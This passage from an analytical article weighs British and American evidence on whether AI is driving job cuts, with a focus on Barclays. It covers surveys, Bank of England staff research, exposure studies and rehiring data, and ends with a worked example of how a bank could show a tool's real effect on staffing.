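British companies told Morgan Stanley in a survey that AI had caused a net loss of 8% of their jobs in 12 months, twice the international average, according to The Star's *AI-driven job cuts weigh most heavily on Britain* (2026). But the survey included only companies that had used AI for at least a year. Digital Watch's *The UK labour market feels a sharper impact from AI use* lists retail, property, transport, healthcare equipment and car manufacturing among the industries surveyed, but does not mention banking.

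The details are also hard to believe. HRreview reports that companies across all the countries had eliminated 11% of roles because of AI and left another 12% unfilled, for a net loss of about 4%. To end up there, they must have created new roles equal to about 19% of their workforce. Changes that large within a year are hard to reconcile with the official survey, even allowing for how the companies were chosen. The British result also came from weaker job creation, since British firms removed about as many roles as firms elsewhere.

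### British job adverts and employment records

Researchers can avoid relying on employers' explanations by comparing jobs AI could do with jobs it couldn't. They score each occupation by how many of its tasks AI can perform, which they call its exposure, and track job adverts or employment over time.

*Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), a post on a Bank of England staff blog, compared 26 groups of occupations using data up to early 2026. Online job adverts fell by 15% in the third of occupations most exposed to AI, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed third. They fell by 23% in customer service and 22% in administrative work, where banks employ many people. Highly exposed occupations make up 84% of jobs in finance.

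An earlier post on the same blog, *Generative AI* (Egan, 2026), found that new adverts for the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by almost 40% since mid-2022, more than double the fall for the least exposed. But neither Egan nor Schlicht concluded that AI was the cause. British employers had hired too many people after the pandemic, and Schlicht notes that the most exposed industries were also those that remote working had changed most.

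The strongest British evidence that AI reduces employment comes from Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London. He used millions of job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025 to compare firms whose workforces were more exposed to AI with firms whose workforces were less exposed. The two groups followed similar paths until ChatGPT appeared. The highly exposed firms then reduced employment by 4.5% on average and junior jobs by 5.8%, PoliticsHome reports. They also became 16 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies, according to Egan.

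Even so, Klein Teeselink doesn't think his results prove that AI is replacing workers. He told Singh (2026), in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, that they "could all just reflect uncertainty", because firms may hire fewer people while they wait to see how many they will need. Such a firm could honestly say that AI had influenced its staffing, even though it hadn't replaced anyone with AI.

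Bloomberg Economics was more sceptical in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *AI Wrongly Blamed for Britain's Job Losses, Analysis Suggests* (2026) reports that vacancies in jobs exposed to AI were already falling before ChatGPT's release. They fell further just afterwards but have risen since the summer of 2024. Tax records also show that several industries vulnerable to AI have more private-sector workers than they did before ChatGPT.

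These findings don't necessarily contradict the Bank staff's figures. If vacancies fell a long way in 2022 and 2023 and then recovered slightly, they would still be well below their peak. But this timing makes AI a less likely cause, because the tools became far more capable after 2024 and their effect should have grown.

Employers had other reasons to cut jobs. In April 2025 the government raised employer National Insurance, a tax on wages. The Bank of England's *Latest results from the Decision Maker Panel survey* (2025) found that employment growth had weakened sharply at firms that reduced staff in response, but stayed at around 2.1% at firms that did not. A company that cut jobs because of the tax might well prefer to attribute the cuts to AI.

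If banks were replacing staff with AI and still doing the same work, they should produce more per hour worked. *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (Batten, 2026) found that finance and insurance pulled down British productivity growth between 2023 and 2025, although the industry had been quick to adopt AI. This is weak evidence against large-scale replacement, because a bank's output is hard to measure and the period ended before Barclays' latest cuts.

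### Evidence from the United States

American researchers have larger datasets, and several have found that AI mainly affects young workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed 62 million workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as adopting generative AI if it advertised for staff to integrate it into the business. Junior employment at those firms fell sharply compared with other firms, but senior employment hardly changed. The fall came mainly from slower hiring rather than dismissals.

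*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews conflicting findings on whether AI has reduced employment. Payroll records showed a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But a study of the official US household survey found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. Another study found that adverts for junior and senior posts had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022, whereas one would expect junior adverts to have fallen more if AI were mainly replacing beginners.

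The most recent data come from an updated version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which compares early 2023 with the first half of 2026. Total employment in occupations exposed to AI did not change significantly, but the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's exposure. Most of the decline was in office support, especially customer service, rather than in the technical jobs where AI had improved the most.

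This pattern makes an AI effect in Barclays' call centres and back offices more plausible, but does little to support Cross's statement about developers. Barclays is cutting existing posts, whereas most of these studies find that AI's effect comes through reduced hiring. However, the data include only six months of AI agents, which can carry out whole tasks, and software development is one of the areas where agents are most useful.

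### Companies that hire again

If a company says that AI has replaced a job and then hires someone to do it, the claim was probably wrong. Careerminds, another outplacement firm, surveyed 600 human resources professionals in February 2026. More than half said their organisations had rehired for roles within six months of eliminating them, according to Human Resources Director.

The survey counts organisations rather than jobs, so it does not show what share of the cut jobs were refilled. A company that cut 200 posts and refilled three could give the same answer as one that refilled 150. The result also depends on what respondents remember and how they understood "eliminated". Careerminds has a commercial interest in the result, because evidence that employers regret their cuts can help it sell advice on handling them.

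Rehiring also doesn't prove AI washing. Managers may have sincerely expected a tool to do the work and found that it couldn't, or business may have picked up.

### What a company would have to publish

Magrini's advice to employers, reported by Human Resources Director, is also a good starting point for checking their claims. She recommends defining the problem AI is meant to solve, deciding how to measure success and comparing the results with the existing way of working. A company that planned this before introducing a tool, and published the measurements, would find it much harder to invent an AI explanation for job cuts afterwards.

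To check such a claim, outsiders would need to know how many full-time equivalents each large team had before and after the cuts, when its staff began using the tool, and how much work they completed. They would also need error rates, because a team can shrink by letting the quality of its work fall. The company would also have to disclose any work it had moved to contractors, suppliers or other offices, and how many of the cut posts it refilled within a year.

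Suppose a bank has two teams of 100 people who check business customers, and gives only one of them an AI tool. A year later, the team with the tool has 80 people and the other has 95, and both still handle 50,000 cases with the same error rate. The tool probably accounts for about 15 of the 20 jobs the first team lost, since the second team lost five without it. If the first team had also taken on ten contractors, the estimate would fall to about five jobs.

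The comparison works best if the bank chooses at random which team gets the AI tool. Otherwise it might choose the team whose work was easiest to simplify, and the comparison would overstate the tool's effect. An outside auditor could check the figures without publishing anything about individual employees.

Barclays seems to collect some of this information already. It disclosed the fall in call centre volumes, but a reader would also need to know how many agents it employed before and after, and which of them used AI.
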